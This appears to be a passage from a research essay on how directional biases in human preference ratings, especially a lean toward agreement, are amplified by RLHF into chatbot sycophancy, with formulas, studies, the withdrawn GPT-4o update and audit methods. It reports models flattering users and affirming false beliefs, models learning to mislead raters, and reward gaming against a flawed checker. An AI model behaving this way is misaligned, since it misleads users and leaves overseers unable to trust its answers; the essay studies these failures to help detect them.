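Sharma and colleagues also tested people on 266 common misconceptions. For each one, crowdworkers who could not check facts chose between an answer that corrected the user and a persuasive answer that agreed. They usually preferred the correction, but less reliably on harder topics. Because the user was always wrong, workers could only err by choosing the answer that agreed. The test therefore shows that persuasive falsehoods can fool people, but not whether people are biased toward agreement.

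### A larger retest in 2026

In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) used HH-RLHF and two other sets of human choices, and separated cases where the user was right from cases where the user was wrong. An AI grader gave the user's claims labels such as valid, invalid or contested, then scored how far each answer agreed with the user. The grader matched human labels on about 92% of test items.

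The table gives the percentage of comparisons in which the more agreeable answer was preferred, minus the percentage in which the less agreeable one was.

| User's claim | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid, factual | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Contested, factual | +9.8 | +7.8 | +1.1 |
| Contested, moral or interpersonal | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
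| Invalid, moral or interpersonal | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

Raters' overall preference for agreement is weak, and the most common result in all three datasets was a tie. When ties are excluded, the more agreeable answer won about 59% of the time in HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena and about 52% in Community Alignment. Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that these figures weaken the simple explanation that raters teach models to flatter because they generally like agreement.

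That conclusion seems right for the average, but the bottom row deserves more attention. If raters simply preferred accurate answers, the numbers would be positive where the user is right and negative where the user is wrong. Only Community Alignment has that pattern. In Chatbot Arena, raters leaned more strongly toward agreeable answers on invalid moral and interpersonal claims than on valid factual ones. However, whether a moral claim is invalid is partly a matter of opinion. The analysis also doesn't control for an answer's other qualities, so a more agreeable answer may have won because it was kinder or better written.

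### Confident wording

Raters can also favor a particular tone, whether or not the answer agrees with the user's beliefs. Hosking and colleagues gave models hidden instructions to sound either authoritative or cautious when answering the same kinds of request. Crowdworkers marked the factual errors they noticed, and the researchers carefully checked 300 of the answers themselves. The crowdworkers missed errors in general, and they missed more when the answer was assertive.

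The crowdworkers erred in the other direction on cautious answers. They reported more factual errors in these than in ordinary answers, while the authors found fewer. The authors knew what they were looking for, so their own judgments could be biased too. But carelessness doesn't easily explain the reversal, because a careless rater would miss errors in both kinds of answer.

Factual accuracy also had little influence on overall scores. When a separate group rated answers from 1 to 5 by whatever criteria they thought important, refusals to answer lowered the score most, and factual errors much less. Assertiveness and overall quality were strongly correlated (0.68, where 1 is perfect), but it's unclear which caused the other, since good answers may simply sound confident.

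### Whether raters share the lean

Ratings in HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena show a net lean toward agreement, which means the raters who favour agreement outweigh those who don't. More ratings from the same pools would therefore not remove the lean.

However, the lean nearly disappears in Community Alignment, whose annotators came from five countries and whose purpose was to study differences in values. Those annotators differ from the others in who they are, what they read and what the researchers asked them to judge, and any of these differences could explain why.

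Instructions can shift the preferences of a whole pool of raters in the same direction. Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025), in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, found that people's preferences depend partly on how capable they think the AI is, and that priming them to change this belief changes their preferences. In their example, a car can take a short road along a cliff or a longer safe one. The short road is better only if the car will drive well, so someone who overrates the car may prefer the wrong route. A company that tells all its raters that a model is excellent could give them all the same bias.

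Shared working conditions could have a similar effect. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* hypothesizes that fatigue or distress might bias many raters in the same direction at once, but nobody has measured this in ratings of chatbot answers.

Agreement among raters can't show whether they share a bias. Research on crowdsourced fact-checking, such as *In Crowd Veritas* (2025), distinguishes workers' agreement with experts from their agreement with one another. Workers can agree with one another because they are right or because they are all wrong in the same way. The same problem arises with AI judges, and *When LLM judges agree, should we believe them?* (Podkopaev, 2026) recommends giving less weight to judges whose outputs are highly correlated.

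### What raters gain from their choices

The sales managers at the chemical company had a reason to want high forecasts. Paid raters seldom have such a reason to favor one answer, but the way they earn money can still bias their ratings in one direction.

Suppose a rater earns $1 per comparison. She makes $30 an hour if she spends two minutes on each, but only $3 if she spends 20 minutes checking the facts, as Recchia and colleagues asked their freelancers to do. Pay per task therefore rewards quick judgments, and it is easier to see at a glance whether an answer sounds confident than whether it is true. As a result, she will choose the assertive answer too often, even if she doesn't care which one wins.

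Recchia and colleagues also paid per task, at $17.50 a question, but they asked freelancers to research each one for about 20 minutes and record their screens, which made rushing easier to spot. Many commercial jobs pay by the hour, which removes the reward for rushing but doesn't pay raters more for being right. On 4 December 2026, AITraining.jobs' *The AI Training Rate Card* counted 3,988 open roles with a stated hourly rate. For work in law, medicine and finance, rates ranged from $24 on one platform to $300 on another.

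Workers also need to stay eligible for future jobs. Recchia and colleagues' first study accepted only people with approval ratings of at least 97% from earlier tasks, and Hosking and colleagues required 100%. Workers protect their ratings by giving answers the person checking their work will accept, whether or not those answers are correct.

Companies may check a rater's work by comparing it with other raters' choices. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* describes this kind of quality control as standard. Outsiders can't easily establish how many companies tie pay to agreement. Workers may not know either, since the Communications Workers of America's *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine* lists unclear evaluation metrics among the problems facing American data workers.

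Rewarding raters for agreeing with each other can keep an error they share from being corrected. Suppose Dana's colleagues make mistakes at the same rate as she does. In 50 pairs where the user is wrong, each colleague picks the answer that wrongly agrees with the user 18 times on average. Suppose they are wrong on 20% of the 30 easy pairs and 60% of the 20 subtle ones. The company scores each rater by how often she matches a randomly chosen colleague.

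| Rater | Correct picks | Matches on easy pairs | Matches on subtle pairs | Total matches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right on every pair | 50 | 24 | 8 | 32 |
| Right on easy pairs, fooled by every subtle one | 30 | 24 | 12 | 36 |

The perfect rater matches her colleagues 64% of the time, and the rater who falls for every subtle falsehood matches them 72% of the time. If the company gives bonuses or further work to the raters with the highest scores, it will favour the second rater. Over time, its pool of raters will become more biased while agreement among them rises. Scoring by agreement discourages mistakes as intended on the easy pairs, where most colleagues are right, but it encourages any mistake that the majority makes.

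Paying for correct answers avoids this problem but may not remove a directional bias. Recchia and colleagues offered 39 of their freelancers an extra $15 for each correct answer, and these people still became more confident in wrong answers. Raters in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) also earned more for correct verdicts, yet they approved more wrong answers after the model had trained on a substitute for human approval. Small-business owners lost about three quarters of their optimism when an accurate forecast could earn them $400. This loose comparison suggests that the owners could have been more realistic all along, whereas the raters didn't know which answers were wrong.

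### Users as judges of their own questions

Users who vote on answers to their own questions are more like the sales manager, because they may enjoy hearing that they are right. Chatbot Arena collects such votes on a public website, while HH-RLHF used crowdworkers who judged answers as if they had written the requests themselves. In Bhattacharjee and colleagues' data, the real users leaned toward agreement slightly less than the crowdworkers overall, but more when the stakes were high. As the stakes of a claim rose from low to high, the lean increased from 7.8% to 16.3% among real users and fell from 12.5% to 2.9% among crowdworkers.

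Someone asking about a quarrel with her sister may want to hear that she is right, and so judge the answers less fairly than someone paid to imagine the quarrel. That would explain the figures, and also the 23.4% for invalid moral and interpersonal claims. But the two datasets also differ in their questions and in the models that wrote the answers, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of judging answers to one's own question. Testing that would require users and strangers to judge the same pairs.

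### Where the comparison with forecasters fails

Earnings forecasts can eventually be compared with the actual figures, so analysts find out how wrong they were, and their readers can measure the bias and subtract it. Most ratings of AI answers have no later outcome to check them against. A rater and her employer may never learn that she approved a false statement about evidence law. To measure raters' bias, someone has to pay for reference answers, as Recchia and colleagues did when they hired experts to verify their questions.

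The studies that measure accuracy cover only questions whose answers someone can check. A rater's bias on those questions might differ from her bias when she rates advice about a quarrel, where there is often no right answer.

Forecasters also tend to know more about their subject. Analysts talk to company managers, and sales planners can ask about next month's promotion, whereas Recchia and colleagues deliberately chose subjects that their participants knew little about. A few people in the second study had professional experience in law or medicine. It made no detectable difference, but only some of the questions were in their field. These results don't show how lawyers would do against a current model on legal questions alone, which is important now that AI companies pay professionals to rate answers.

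### Lower noise and added skew in the same raters

None of these studies measured whether the same raters became less noisy and more skewed. Measuring noise requires people to judge the same answers more than once, or a model that separates random scatter from real differences between people, and measuring skew requires reference answers. Hosking and colleagues had expert marks and repeated ratings by different people, but they didn't split the errors into bias and noise. Sharma and colleagues' analysis and the 2026 retest used pooled choices, so neither could measure how consistent any one rater was.

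The closest thing to such evidence is the spread of scores in Recchia and colleagues' second study. Of the ten people who never saw GPT-4's answers, two scored 90% and 88%, higher than all 106 people in the main study, and two scored 50% and 58%. The standard deviation of their scores was 12 percentage points, compared with 4 points among people who saw GPT-4's answers but not its research list.

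If each person had an independent 74% chance of being right on every question, scores over 48 questions would have a standard deviation of about 6 points. The actual spread of four points is narrower, which suggests that people tended to get the same questions right and the same ones wrong, as they would if most of them followed GPT-4. Pooling their answers would then preserve GPT-4's mistakes.

The evidence is suggestive at best, because the researchers recruited the ten separately instead of assigning them at random, the spread of people's scores reflects skill as well as noise, and some questions were probably hard for everyone. GPT-4's answers may have made people more alike without making them more accurate, since average accuracy was about the same in both groups.

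## How a small skew in ratings grows during training

Researchers have found a small lean toward agreement in human ratings. In the two datasets where it was clearest, raters picked the more agreeable answer about 59% of the time when they didn't call a tie. A chatbot trained on such ratings can agree much more often than that, because training shifts the model toward whatever scores higher, even if the lead is slight, rather than copying raters' choices in proportion.

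### Random errors and shared leans

Suppose raters pick answer A over answer B 80% of the time, and a software fault then reverses 20% of the recorded choices at random. A keeps four fifths of its 80% and gains a fifth of B's 20%, so it wins 64% + 4% = 68% of the recorded comparisons. Its lead on the Bradley-Terry scale falls from 1.39 points to 0.75, but it would stay ahead at any rate of random reversal below 50%. Random reversals also can't create a preference between two answers that raters like equally, because each would still win 50% of the time.

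The smaller lead may hardly matter by the end of training. Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, prove a formula for the case of two possible answers. If a share $p$ of raters prefer an answer, the ideal trained model gives it with a probability proportional to

$$\text{starting probability} \times p^{1/\beta}$$

β is the weight of the penalty for drifting away from the starting model. Developers typically set it between 0.01 and 0.1, and at 0.1 the formula raises each answer's share of the raters to the tenth power. If the starting model gives A and B equally often and 80% of raters prefer A, the trained model gives A 99.9999% of the time. With the reversed labels, the preference for A is 68%, and the trained model still gives A 99.95% of the time.

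A bias that raters share shifts the average result, and collecting more ratings doesn't correct this. Suppose raters choose an agreeable answer over an equally good one 53% of the time. In 100 comparisons, chance typically shifts the result by about 5 percentage points, so the bias could easily go unnoticed. In 10,000 comparisons, chance shifts it by only about half a point, and a reward model fitted to them will learn the bias quite accurately.

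*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* shows how a 53% preference could arise if only some ratings are affected. If stressful working conditions shift a fifth of the ratings by 15 percentage points toward one kind of answer, the whole dataset shifts by 3 points. The paper also considers raters who work in groups under the same conditions. In its example, 1,000 raters in groups of 200, with a correlation of 0.1 within each group, give about as much statistical information as 48 independent raters. The correlation makes the estimate less precise but leaves the average shift at 3 points. (The values are illustrative.)

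Panels of judges have the same weakness. Arbuzov (2026), in *Decision System Engineering*, calculates that averaging the scores of twelve judges whose biases have a correlation of 0.9 cuts random noise to 0.29 of one judge's noise, but reduces bias only about as well as 1.1 independent judges would.

A developer also cannot find the shared lean by studying the ratings more closely. *BA-DPO* (Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi, 2026) proves that comparisons alone cannot distinguish a trait that makes answers better from one that every rater is equally biased toward, because both produce the same choices. If raters judge enough of the same pairs, the data show which raters favour the trait more than others, but finding their average lean requires an outside standard.

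### What the two kinds of error do to a model in training

*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) compared random and systematic errors by training models on arithmetic problems. An automatic checker replaced human raters, so the researchers knew every right answer and could choose which errors to add. When the checker rewarded a random 20% of wrong answers, or did not reward a random 50% of right ones, the models learned more slowly but ended up about as accurate as with an error-free checker.

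Rewarding a particular kind of wrong answer did more damage. When the checker accepted any answer containing the word "Certainly", accuracy stopped improving too early. When the word was "python", accuracy fell almost to zero, because the model learned to write what looked like program code with an arbitrary number as the result. Some systematic errors did little harm. When the checker rejected correct answers written in a certain format, the model learned to avoid that format and kept improving.

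The checker's overall error rate did not predict how training would turn out. In one comparison, a checker with errors skewed to one side of the right answer made training collapse, while one with symmetrical errors and a higher error rate only made accuracy level off. An auditor who compared the two by overall accuracy alone would have recommended the checker that caused the collapse.

*Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on such automatic checks, finds the same broad pattern, with two qualifications. Systematic errors do limited damage if the model can't learn to trigger them. Random errors can also lower final accuracy when training has a fixed budget and a penalty for drift, though how much depends strongly on the model. Raters' preference for agreement is probably the more harmful kind of systematic error, because a chatbot can easily learn to agree.

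### How 53% becomes 73%

Take the 53% preference for an agreeable answer over an equally good one. An exact Bradley-Terry fit gives agreeable answers a lead of

$$\ln(0.53/0.47) \approx 0.12 \text{ points}$$

If training goes all the way to its ideal result, it multiplies the odds of an agreeable answer by a factor that depends on this lead and the penalty weight:

$$\text{new odds} = \text{old odds} \times e^{0.12/\beta}$$

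Suppose the starting model gives agreeable answers 20% of the time, or odds of 0.25. With a penalty weight of 0.1, training multiplies the odds by about 3.3, to 0.83, which raises the share of agreeable answers to about 45%. With a penalty weight of 0.05, the factor is about 11 and the share rises to about 73%. Halving the penalty weight squares the factor, so a modest change in this setting has a large effect.

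| Agreeable answers before training | After, β = 0.1 | After, β = 0.05 | After, β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3% | 10% | 99.9% |
| 20% | 45% | 73% | over 99.99% |
| 50% | 77% | 92% | over 99.99% |

Random noise would weaken this effect. If a fault reversed a random 20% of the labels, the 53% preference would look like 51.8%. With a penalty weight of 0.1, the share would then rise from 20% to 34% instead of 45%.

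The percentages in the table are not forecasts for any real chatbot, because the example simplifies in three ways. It assumes that the reward model fits the ratings exactly, but a real one has to score answers to thousands of different prompts with the same parameters and may understate or exaggerate a small preference. It also assumes that every agreeable answer scores 0.12 points higher than every other answer, when real answers differ in many ways that raters care about. Finally, it assumes that training continues until no further change would raise the score by more than the penalty, but developers usually stop sooner.

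Experiments with an artificial bias show this kind of growth. Ferrara and colleagues signed each answer in a dataset with a first name typical of women or men and of Black or white Americans. They simulated 60 annotators with an average bias of about 1 point toward women's names and toward names typical of Black Americans.

Two models were trained by direct preference optimization, which fits a model to the comparisons without a separate reward model but is designed to reach the same ideal result as training with one. Before training, the models used each group of names about half the time. Afterwards, the probability was about 96% for a woman's name and about 99% for a name typical of Black Americans. A third of the annotators had leaned the other way on race, which reduced the average preference in the data but did not prevent the shift.

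A bias of 1 point is large, since the favored option would win 73% of otherwise equal comparisons. These results don't show how much a lead of 0.12 would shift a real model. At penalty weights of 0.1 or below, the formula would put both names above 99.9%, so if Ferrara and colleagues used a typical weight, their training stopped before reaching the optimum the formula predicts.

### When agreement grows and when it shrinks

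Real agreeing answers range from subtle to absurd, and corrections vary too, so neither kind has a fixed score. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia allow for this variation in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*. They study prompts in which the user believes something false, so agreeing is always a mistake.

Each possible answer gets a weight, $w = e^{\text{score}/\beta}$. Ideal training multiplies the answer's starting probability by this weight and then rescales all the probabilities so that they add up to 1. If $a$ is 1 for an answer that agrees and 0 for one that corrects, then

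$$\text{change in the rate of agreement} = \frac{\text{cov}(a, w)}{\text{average } w}$$

Both quantities on the right are calculated over the answers the starting model would give. When agreeing answers have higher weights on average than correcting ones, the covariance is positive and agreement becomes more common. In the 53% example with a penalty weight of 0.1, the covariance is 0.37 and the average weight is 1.46. Dividing the covariance by the average weight gives 0.25, the rise from 20% to 45%.

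When the penalty is heavy enough, the weights are almost proportional to the scores plus a constant, so agreement grows if agreeing answers have a higher average score than correcting ones. This simpler rule is the mean-gap condition.

The gap comes from raters' choices between an agreeing answer and a correcting one. For each such mixed pair, Shapira and colleagues calculate the log-odds that raters pick the agreeing answer, which is the logarithm of the ratio between the probability that they pick it and the probability that they pick the correcting one. Their mixed-pair bias statistic is the average of these log-odds. It equals the gap in average scores if the ratings fit the Bradley-Terry model exactly.

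Agreement won't necessarily grow during training even if raters choose it more than half the time. Suppose nine tenths of the agreeing answers to a question are smooth, and raters pick each of them over a correction 60% of the time. The other tenth are so absurd that raters pick them over a correction once in a thousand comparisons. Agreement wins 54% of the comparisons overall. But the smooth answers score 0.41 points above corrections and the absurd ones score 6.9 points below, so the average gap is −0.33 points. By the mean-gap condition, agreement should become less common.

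With a penalty weight of 10, far heavier than developers normally use, agreement falls only from 20% to 19.8%. At a penalty weight of 0.1, it rises from 20% to 93%. Training this strong nearly eliminates the absurd answers, so their terrible scores no longer matter, and the model gives the smooth agreeing answers instead. The mean gap is therefore a poor guide to the effect of strong training when a few answers have extreme scores. Strong training can also favour correction when the average agreeing answer scores higher, if a few corrections score far above everything else.

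In that example, the raters rejected the absurd answers and trained the model to give wrong answers they were worse at catching. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) likewise argue that when AI systems that do safety research are trained on human approval, their remaining mistakes are concentrated among those that reviewers are least likely to notice, and that continued training could make the mistakes even harder to spot. They do not test this experimentally. If they are right, raters who check a trained model will find fewer errors partly because the remaining ones are harder for them to notice.

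The mixed-pair statistic also becomes less reliable when ratings don't fit the Bradley-Terry model. For example, raters might narrowly prefer A to B and B to C but overwhelmingly prefer C to A, and no set of scores can reproduce that. Shapira and colleagues construct a case with four answers in which the statistic is +0.32 but the fitted scores favour correction by 0.07. They also prove that a large enough statistic guarantees the direction despite a poor fit. If all the probabilities lie between 10% and 90%, a statistic of 0.12 is large enough only when the reward model's predictions for mixed pairs are off by less than about 1.1 percentage points on average. Agreement can still grow with a worse fit, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

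### How often reward models favour the wrong answer

Shapira and colleagues then tested how often real reward models give higher scores to agreement with a false belief. They took factual questions and added pressure from the user. In some prompts the user suggested a wrong answer, such as that muscle turns into fat without exercise, and in others the user asked whether the model was sure of its first answer. For each prompt, they had a model write 64 answers that supported the user and 64 that corrected the mistake. Public reward models trained on human preferences then scored all 128.

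The agreeing answers had a higher average score than the corrections on roughly 30% to 40% of prompts. The figure was slightly higher when the user challenged an earlier answer, and similar for reward models that differed more than tenfold in size. Training on these scores would therefore tend to make the chatbot agree with a substantial minority of mistaken users.

Some of the 30% to 40% may reflect style. The researchers got the two sets of answers by giving the model different instructions, and the instruction to support the user may also have made its answers warmer or more confident. They didn't control for tone or length.

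Their next test used best-of-N selection, in which a model writes N answers and the user receives only the one with the highest score. Best-of-N is another form of *optimization pressure*, meaning how strongly training or selection pushes a model toward high-scoring answers. It has no penalty weight, and only the ranking matters. If 20% of answers are agreeable and all of them score higher than the rest, the best of four will be agreeable 59% of the time and the best of sixteen 97% of the time, whether the lead is 0.12 points or 5. With real answers, other differences in quality would often outweigh a very small lead.

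Shapira and colleagues divided prompts into those where agreement had the higher average score and those where correction did. As N grew, best-of-N selection produced more agreement with false beliefs in the first group and less in the second. This result partly follows from the method, since the same reward model sorted the prompts and picked the winning answers. But the sorting used answers written on instruction to agree or correct, and it still predicted the direction of the shift in answers from a different model that had no such instruction.

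A version of that model that had gone through reinforcement learning agreed with false beliefs more often than the original did. Both were existing public models, so this comparison can't show that the measured scores caused the increase.

### What limits the growth

Agreement grows little if the starting model almost never agrees with a false belief. In Shapira and colleagues' formula, the change is proportional to the share of agreeing answers multiplied by the share of correcting ones. That product is 0.25 when the model is evenly split and about 0.01 when it agrees 1% of the time, so a model that is confident of the facts has some protection. The table above shows that a low enough penalty weight can overcome this protection in theory, but in practice the reward model can only score answers that the model writes during training.

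Raters' preference for truth also limits how much the skew grows. In the invented pool of raters who all choose as Dana does, true answers score 1.9 points above false ones, and agreeing with the user adds 1.3 points. An obviously false answer that agrees with the user therefore scores about 0.6 points below a correction. With a penalty weight of 0.1, ideal training would cut such answers from 20% to less than 0.1%. But under the same ratings, a falsehood subtle enough to lose only 1 point for being false scores 0.3 points above a correction, and training would raise its share from 20% to 83%.

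Training doesn't always amplify equal preferences equally, as Ferrara and colleagues found with ratings from 227 real annotators. The annotators favoured longer answers and answers with formatting, such as headings or bullet points, almost equally, by about 1 point each. Training added 96 tokens (words or pieces of words) to an average answer length of 289 in the smaller of two models, and 68 to an average of 310 in the larger. But the share of formatted answers rose by only 3.5 percentage points in the smaller model and less than 1 in the larger, and both of these increases were within the margin of error.

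The starting share doesn't explain this difference, because although more than half of the answers were already formatted, there was still plenty of room for growth. Other measurements showed that the models had learned some of the preference for formatting, though it hardly changed their answers. Ferrara and colleagues' result suggests that the size of a skew in the ratings is not enough to predict how much a model's behaviour will change.

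### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

On Friday 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, that made the model too eager to please. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them toward impulsive actions. By Sunday the company could see that something was wrong, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version.

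OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once, each with its own weight. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, along with changes to memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself. The company initially believed that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that user feedback had probably amplified the shift toward it.

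An invented example shows how a new signal could have such a large effect. Suppose the main signal scores corrections 1 point above false agreement, while user feedback scores false agreement 2 points above corrections. If user feedback has 20% of the weight, corrections lead by 0.4 points. If it has 40%, false agreement leads by 0.2 points. With a penalty weight of 0.1 and a starting model evenly split between the two, ideal training would produce false agreement about 2% of the time in the first case and 88% in the second.

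Before the release, OpenAI's standard evaluations generally looked good, and so did an A/B test in which a small number of users tried the new version. The company judges such tests partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks and by which of two answers users prefer. If users' clicks favoured agreement during training, they probably favoured it during the test too, so a more sycophantic model could have looked like an improvement.

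OpenAI had no evaluation for sycophancy among its release checks, and it hadn't explicitly asked its expert testers to look for it. Some of them still said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI released the update anyway because users had responded well, and later called that decision wrong. Its shorter account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributes the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback.

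OpenAI's explanation fits the theory, but the company changed several things at once, and neither account reports results from training the model without the user-feedback signal. So that signal may have caused most of the problem or only a small part of it.

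## How to test preference data for directional skew

Companies that check raters by how often they agree can miss a bias the raters share, because a shared bias doesn't lower agreement and can raise it. OpenAI's user tests similarly failed to reveal the sycophancy in its GPT-4o update.

Suppose two answers are equally good, one of them agrees with the user, and every rater independently picks that one with probability $p$. Two raters then make the same choice with probability

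$$p^2 + (1-p)^2$$

With no lean, two evaluators' choices match 50% of the time. If each picks the agreeing answer 53% of the time, their choices match 50.2% of the time, a rise too small to notice. At 90%, they match 82% of the time, which looks like excellent work. The agreement rate is also the same for 47% as for 53%, so it doesn't show the direction of the lean. An auditor has to compare the ratings with something other than more ratings of the same kind.

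### Counting errors in each direction

The most direct test needs reference answers. The auditor collects 200 questions in which a user states a belief, true in half of them and false in the other half. Each question comes with one answer that agrees with the user and one that contradicts. Two invented raters make these mistakes:

| | Wrongly picks agreement | Wrongly picks contradiction | Accuracy | Average signed error |
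|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rater A | 25 | 25 | 75% | 0 |
| Rater B | 45 | 5 | 75% | +0.20 |

An employer who looked only at accuracy would consider the raters interchangeable. If rater B had no lean toward agreement, 45 or more of her 50 mistakes would favour it about twice in a billion tries. A weaker lean is harder to establish, because 50 mistakes have to split about 33 to 17 before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. Accurate raters also take longer to test. A rater who is right 95% of the time makes only 10 mistakes in 200 pairs, and those would have to split 9 to 1.

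The auditor should report the two error rates separately, because the average signed error depends on how often the user is right. B accepts 45% of the false agreeing answers and rejects 5% of the true ones. If the user were right in 180 of the 200 pairs, those rates would produce nine mistakes in each direction, so her average signed error would be zero and her accuracy 91%. Real users are often right, so a random sample of real conversations could easily hide a bias like hers.

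A neutral rater will look sycophantic if the false answers that agree with the user are more persuasive, and so harder to reject, than the false answers that contradict him. One safeguard is to show each pair of answers to two different sets of raters, changing only what the user claims to believe. For example, the user thinks a spoken contract is never binding in one version, and thinks it can be in the other. The answer that agreed with him in the first version contradicts him in the second, so its persuasiveness affects both versions equally.

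Raters may take more care if they recognise the test questions, so the auditor should mix them into ordinary work.

### Changing one trait at a time

A *matched pair* is two answers that are as alike as possible except for one trait, such as length. The auditor needs to know only that the answers are equally right, not whether they are right. Raters who don't care about the trait will pick each version half the time.

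The difficulty is the number of pairs. To detect a win rate of $p$, the auditor needs roughly

$$n = \left(\frac{1.96 \times 0.5 + 0.84\sqrt{p(1-p)}}{p - 0.5}\right)^2$$

The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5% of tests in which no lean exists, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real lean (80% power). Detecting a win rate of 60% takes about 190 independent pairs, while detecting one of 53% takes about 2,200.

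Labels from the same rater aren't independent, because her tastes affect all of them. If each rater supplies 50 labels, and the correlation between labels from the same rater is 0.05, the auditor must multiply the sample size calculated for independent labels by $1 + (50 - 1) \times 0.05 = 3.45$, which brings it to about 7,500.

| Labels from each rater | Labels needed | Raters needed |
|---|---|---|
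| 1 | 2,200 | 2,200 |
| 10 | 3,200 | 320 |
| 50 | 7,500 | 150 |
| 200 | 23,800 | 120 |

Extra labels from the same people soon stop helping. Even if each rater judged an unlimited number of pairs, the auditor would still need about 110 raters. (The correlation of 0.05 is an assumption, and an auditor should estimate it from her own data.)

Making the pairs is also difficult, because rewriting an answer to add a trait can change other things, such as making the phrasing smoother. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) tested five traits: length, list-like structure, jargon, sycophancy and vagueness. They had GPT-4o write an answer, rewrite it to add the trait, and then rewrite the result to remove the trait. They compared the two rewrites with each other, not with the original, so that other effects of rewriting wouldn't be confused with the trait.

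Other traits can still change along with the intended one. In one example, the short answer has a single sentence on the benefits of exercise for the heart, muscles and stress, while the long version adds jogging, a recommended 30 minutes a day and the hormone cortisol. A rater may reject the long version for its technical vocabulary or pick it for the extra facts, rather than because of its length. Before paying for thousands of labels, an auditor should ask someone else to check what besides the intended trait has changed.

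### Training labels, fresh judgments and reward models

Bharadwaj and colleagues measured the same traits in three places, and the results differ enough that an auditor who looked in only one could reach the wrong conclusion.

They first examined 2,500 comparisons from Skywork, a collection that developers use to train reward models. When only one answer had a list-like structure, the label favoured it 65.5% of the time. The equivalent figure for jargon was 54.4%.

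Next, the researchers showed people 100 matched pairs for each trait, collected three judgments on each pair and took the majority. People chose the version with more jargon 20.9% of the time and the longer version 33.7% of the time. Finally, the researchers gave matched pairs to four reward models trained on Skywork, which chose the version with more jargon 47.5% of the time and the longer one 60.1% of the time.

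In the training labels alone, people appear to like jargon slightly, but in the fresh judgments they appear to dislike it strongly. Jargon in ordinary answers often comes with expertise, and raters may have been choosing the expertise. The researchers offer a similar explanation, that the traits were easier to notice in isolation. The rewrites may also have exaggerated the dislike. One turned a remark about healthy weight into "adipocyte lipolysis for BMI normalization", which few people would choose over plain English.

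The reward models also favoured jargon less than half the time, but their rate of 47.5% was much higher than people's and much closer to that of the training labels. One would expect this of models that had learned from pairs in which jargon and expertise went together.

For structure, models and people had similar preferences, in both direction and strength. The models' preference for length is harder to explain. Length correlated with people's choices about as strongly in the training sample as in the fresh judgments, so the labels show no obvious extra pattern favoring length that the models could have learned. A reward model can therefore be biased even if an audit of its labels finds no problem, so it needs its own test.

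Some of the differences may come from who did the judging. Bharadwaj and colleagues describe the Skywork labels as human choices, but the collection mixes labels from people and models. Online workers in the United States and Britain made the new judgments, except those on vagueness. Three of the authors, who knew what the test was for, made those themselves because the questions were technical.

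With a hundred pairs per trait, the test can reliably detect only win rates of about 64% or more, or 36% or less. The results for jargon and length are very unlikely to be due to chance. On sycophancy, people chose the more agreeable version about half the time, but with so few pairs, the true rate could be 53%, or even the 59% that the 2026 retest of HH-RLHF found after excluding ties.

The same data illustrate how little agreement reveals about a lean. On the usable length pairs, all three raters voted the same way only about 16% of the time. Three coins would match 25% of the time. Yet the majority went against the longer version in two pairs out of three. (The 16% follows from a published agreement rate of 71.9%, which counts a unanimous vote as 1 and a two-to-one vote as two thirds. Raters could also call a tie, which makes unanimity slightly rarer.)

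### Estimating a lean from existing choices

An auditor who already has thousands of ratings can estimate a lean without making new pairs. She can fit Sharma and colleagues' formula for raters' choices, a kind of regression, with a separate weight for each rater:

$$P(A \text{ preferred}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\beta_j t + \gamma c)}}$$

$t$ is how much more of the trait is in answer A than in the other answer, $c$ is how much more correct answer A is, and $\beta_j$ is the weight rater $j$ gives to the trait. The average of these weights is the shared lean, and their spread measures how much raters differ.

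(Adding a constant for each rater, a common step in other regressions, doesn't do the same job. In a comparison of two answers, a constant captures only a habit of picking whichever answer comes first.)

*What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) fitted separate weights for the annotators of Community Alignment, the dataset from five countries. Annotators differed most in their preference for paragraphs over bulleted lists. On average they strongly preferred lists, but an estimated 18% preferred paragraphs. The weights for this trait had a standard deviation of 0.42, nearly twice that of the next most divisive trait. If the weights follow a bell curve, as the model assumes, their average is about −0.4, with negative weights indicating a preference for lists.

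In *Verbalized Sampling*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) ran a regression on a less obvious trait. They suspected that raters favour typical text, meaning text that is familiar and easy to process. They measured an answer's typicality by its average log probability per token under a base model, which is trained only to continue text.

They tested this on HelpSteer, a dataset in which people scored each answer separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. In 6,874 pairs where both answers had the same correctness score, typicality predicted which answer scored higher for helpfulness. Its weight was 0.57 using one base model and 0.65 using another, each with a standard error of 0.07. When one answer was more typical by one standard deviation, its chance of being rated more helpful rose from 50% to about 59%. When they used all 28,283 pairs and controlled for correctness in the regression,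 the weights fell slightly, to between 0.46 and 0.49.

The raters favoured typical text, and chance is a very poor explanation for it. It is less clear whether this was a mistake, because an answer can be typical because it is clear and grammatical. Those are good reasons to call it helpful, and correctness scores don't measure either quality.

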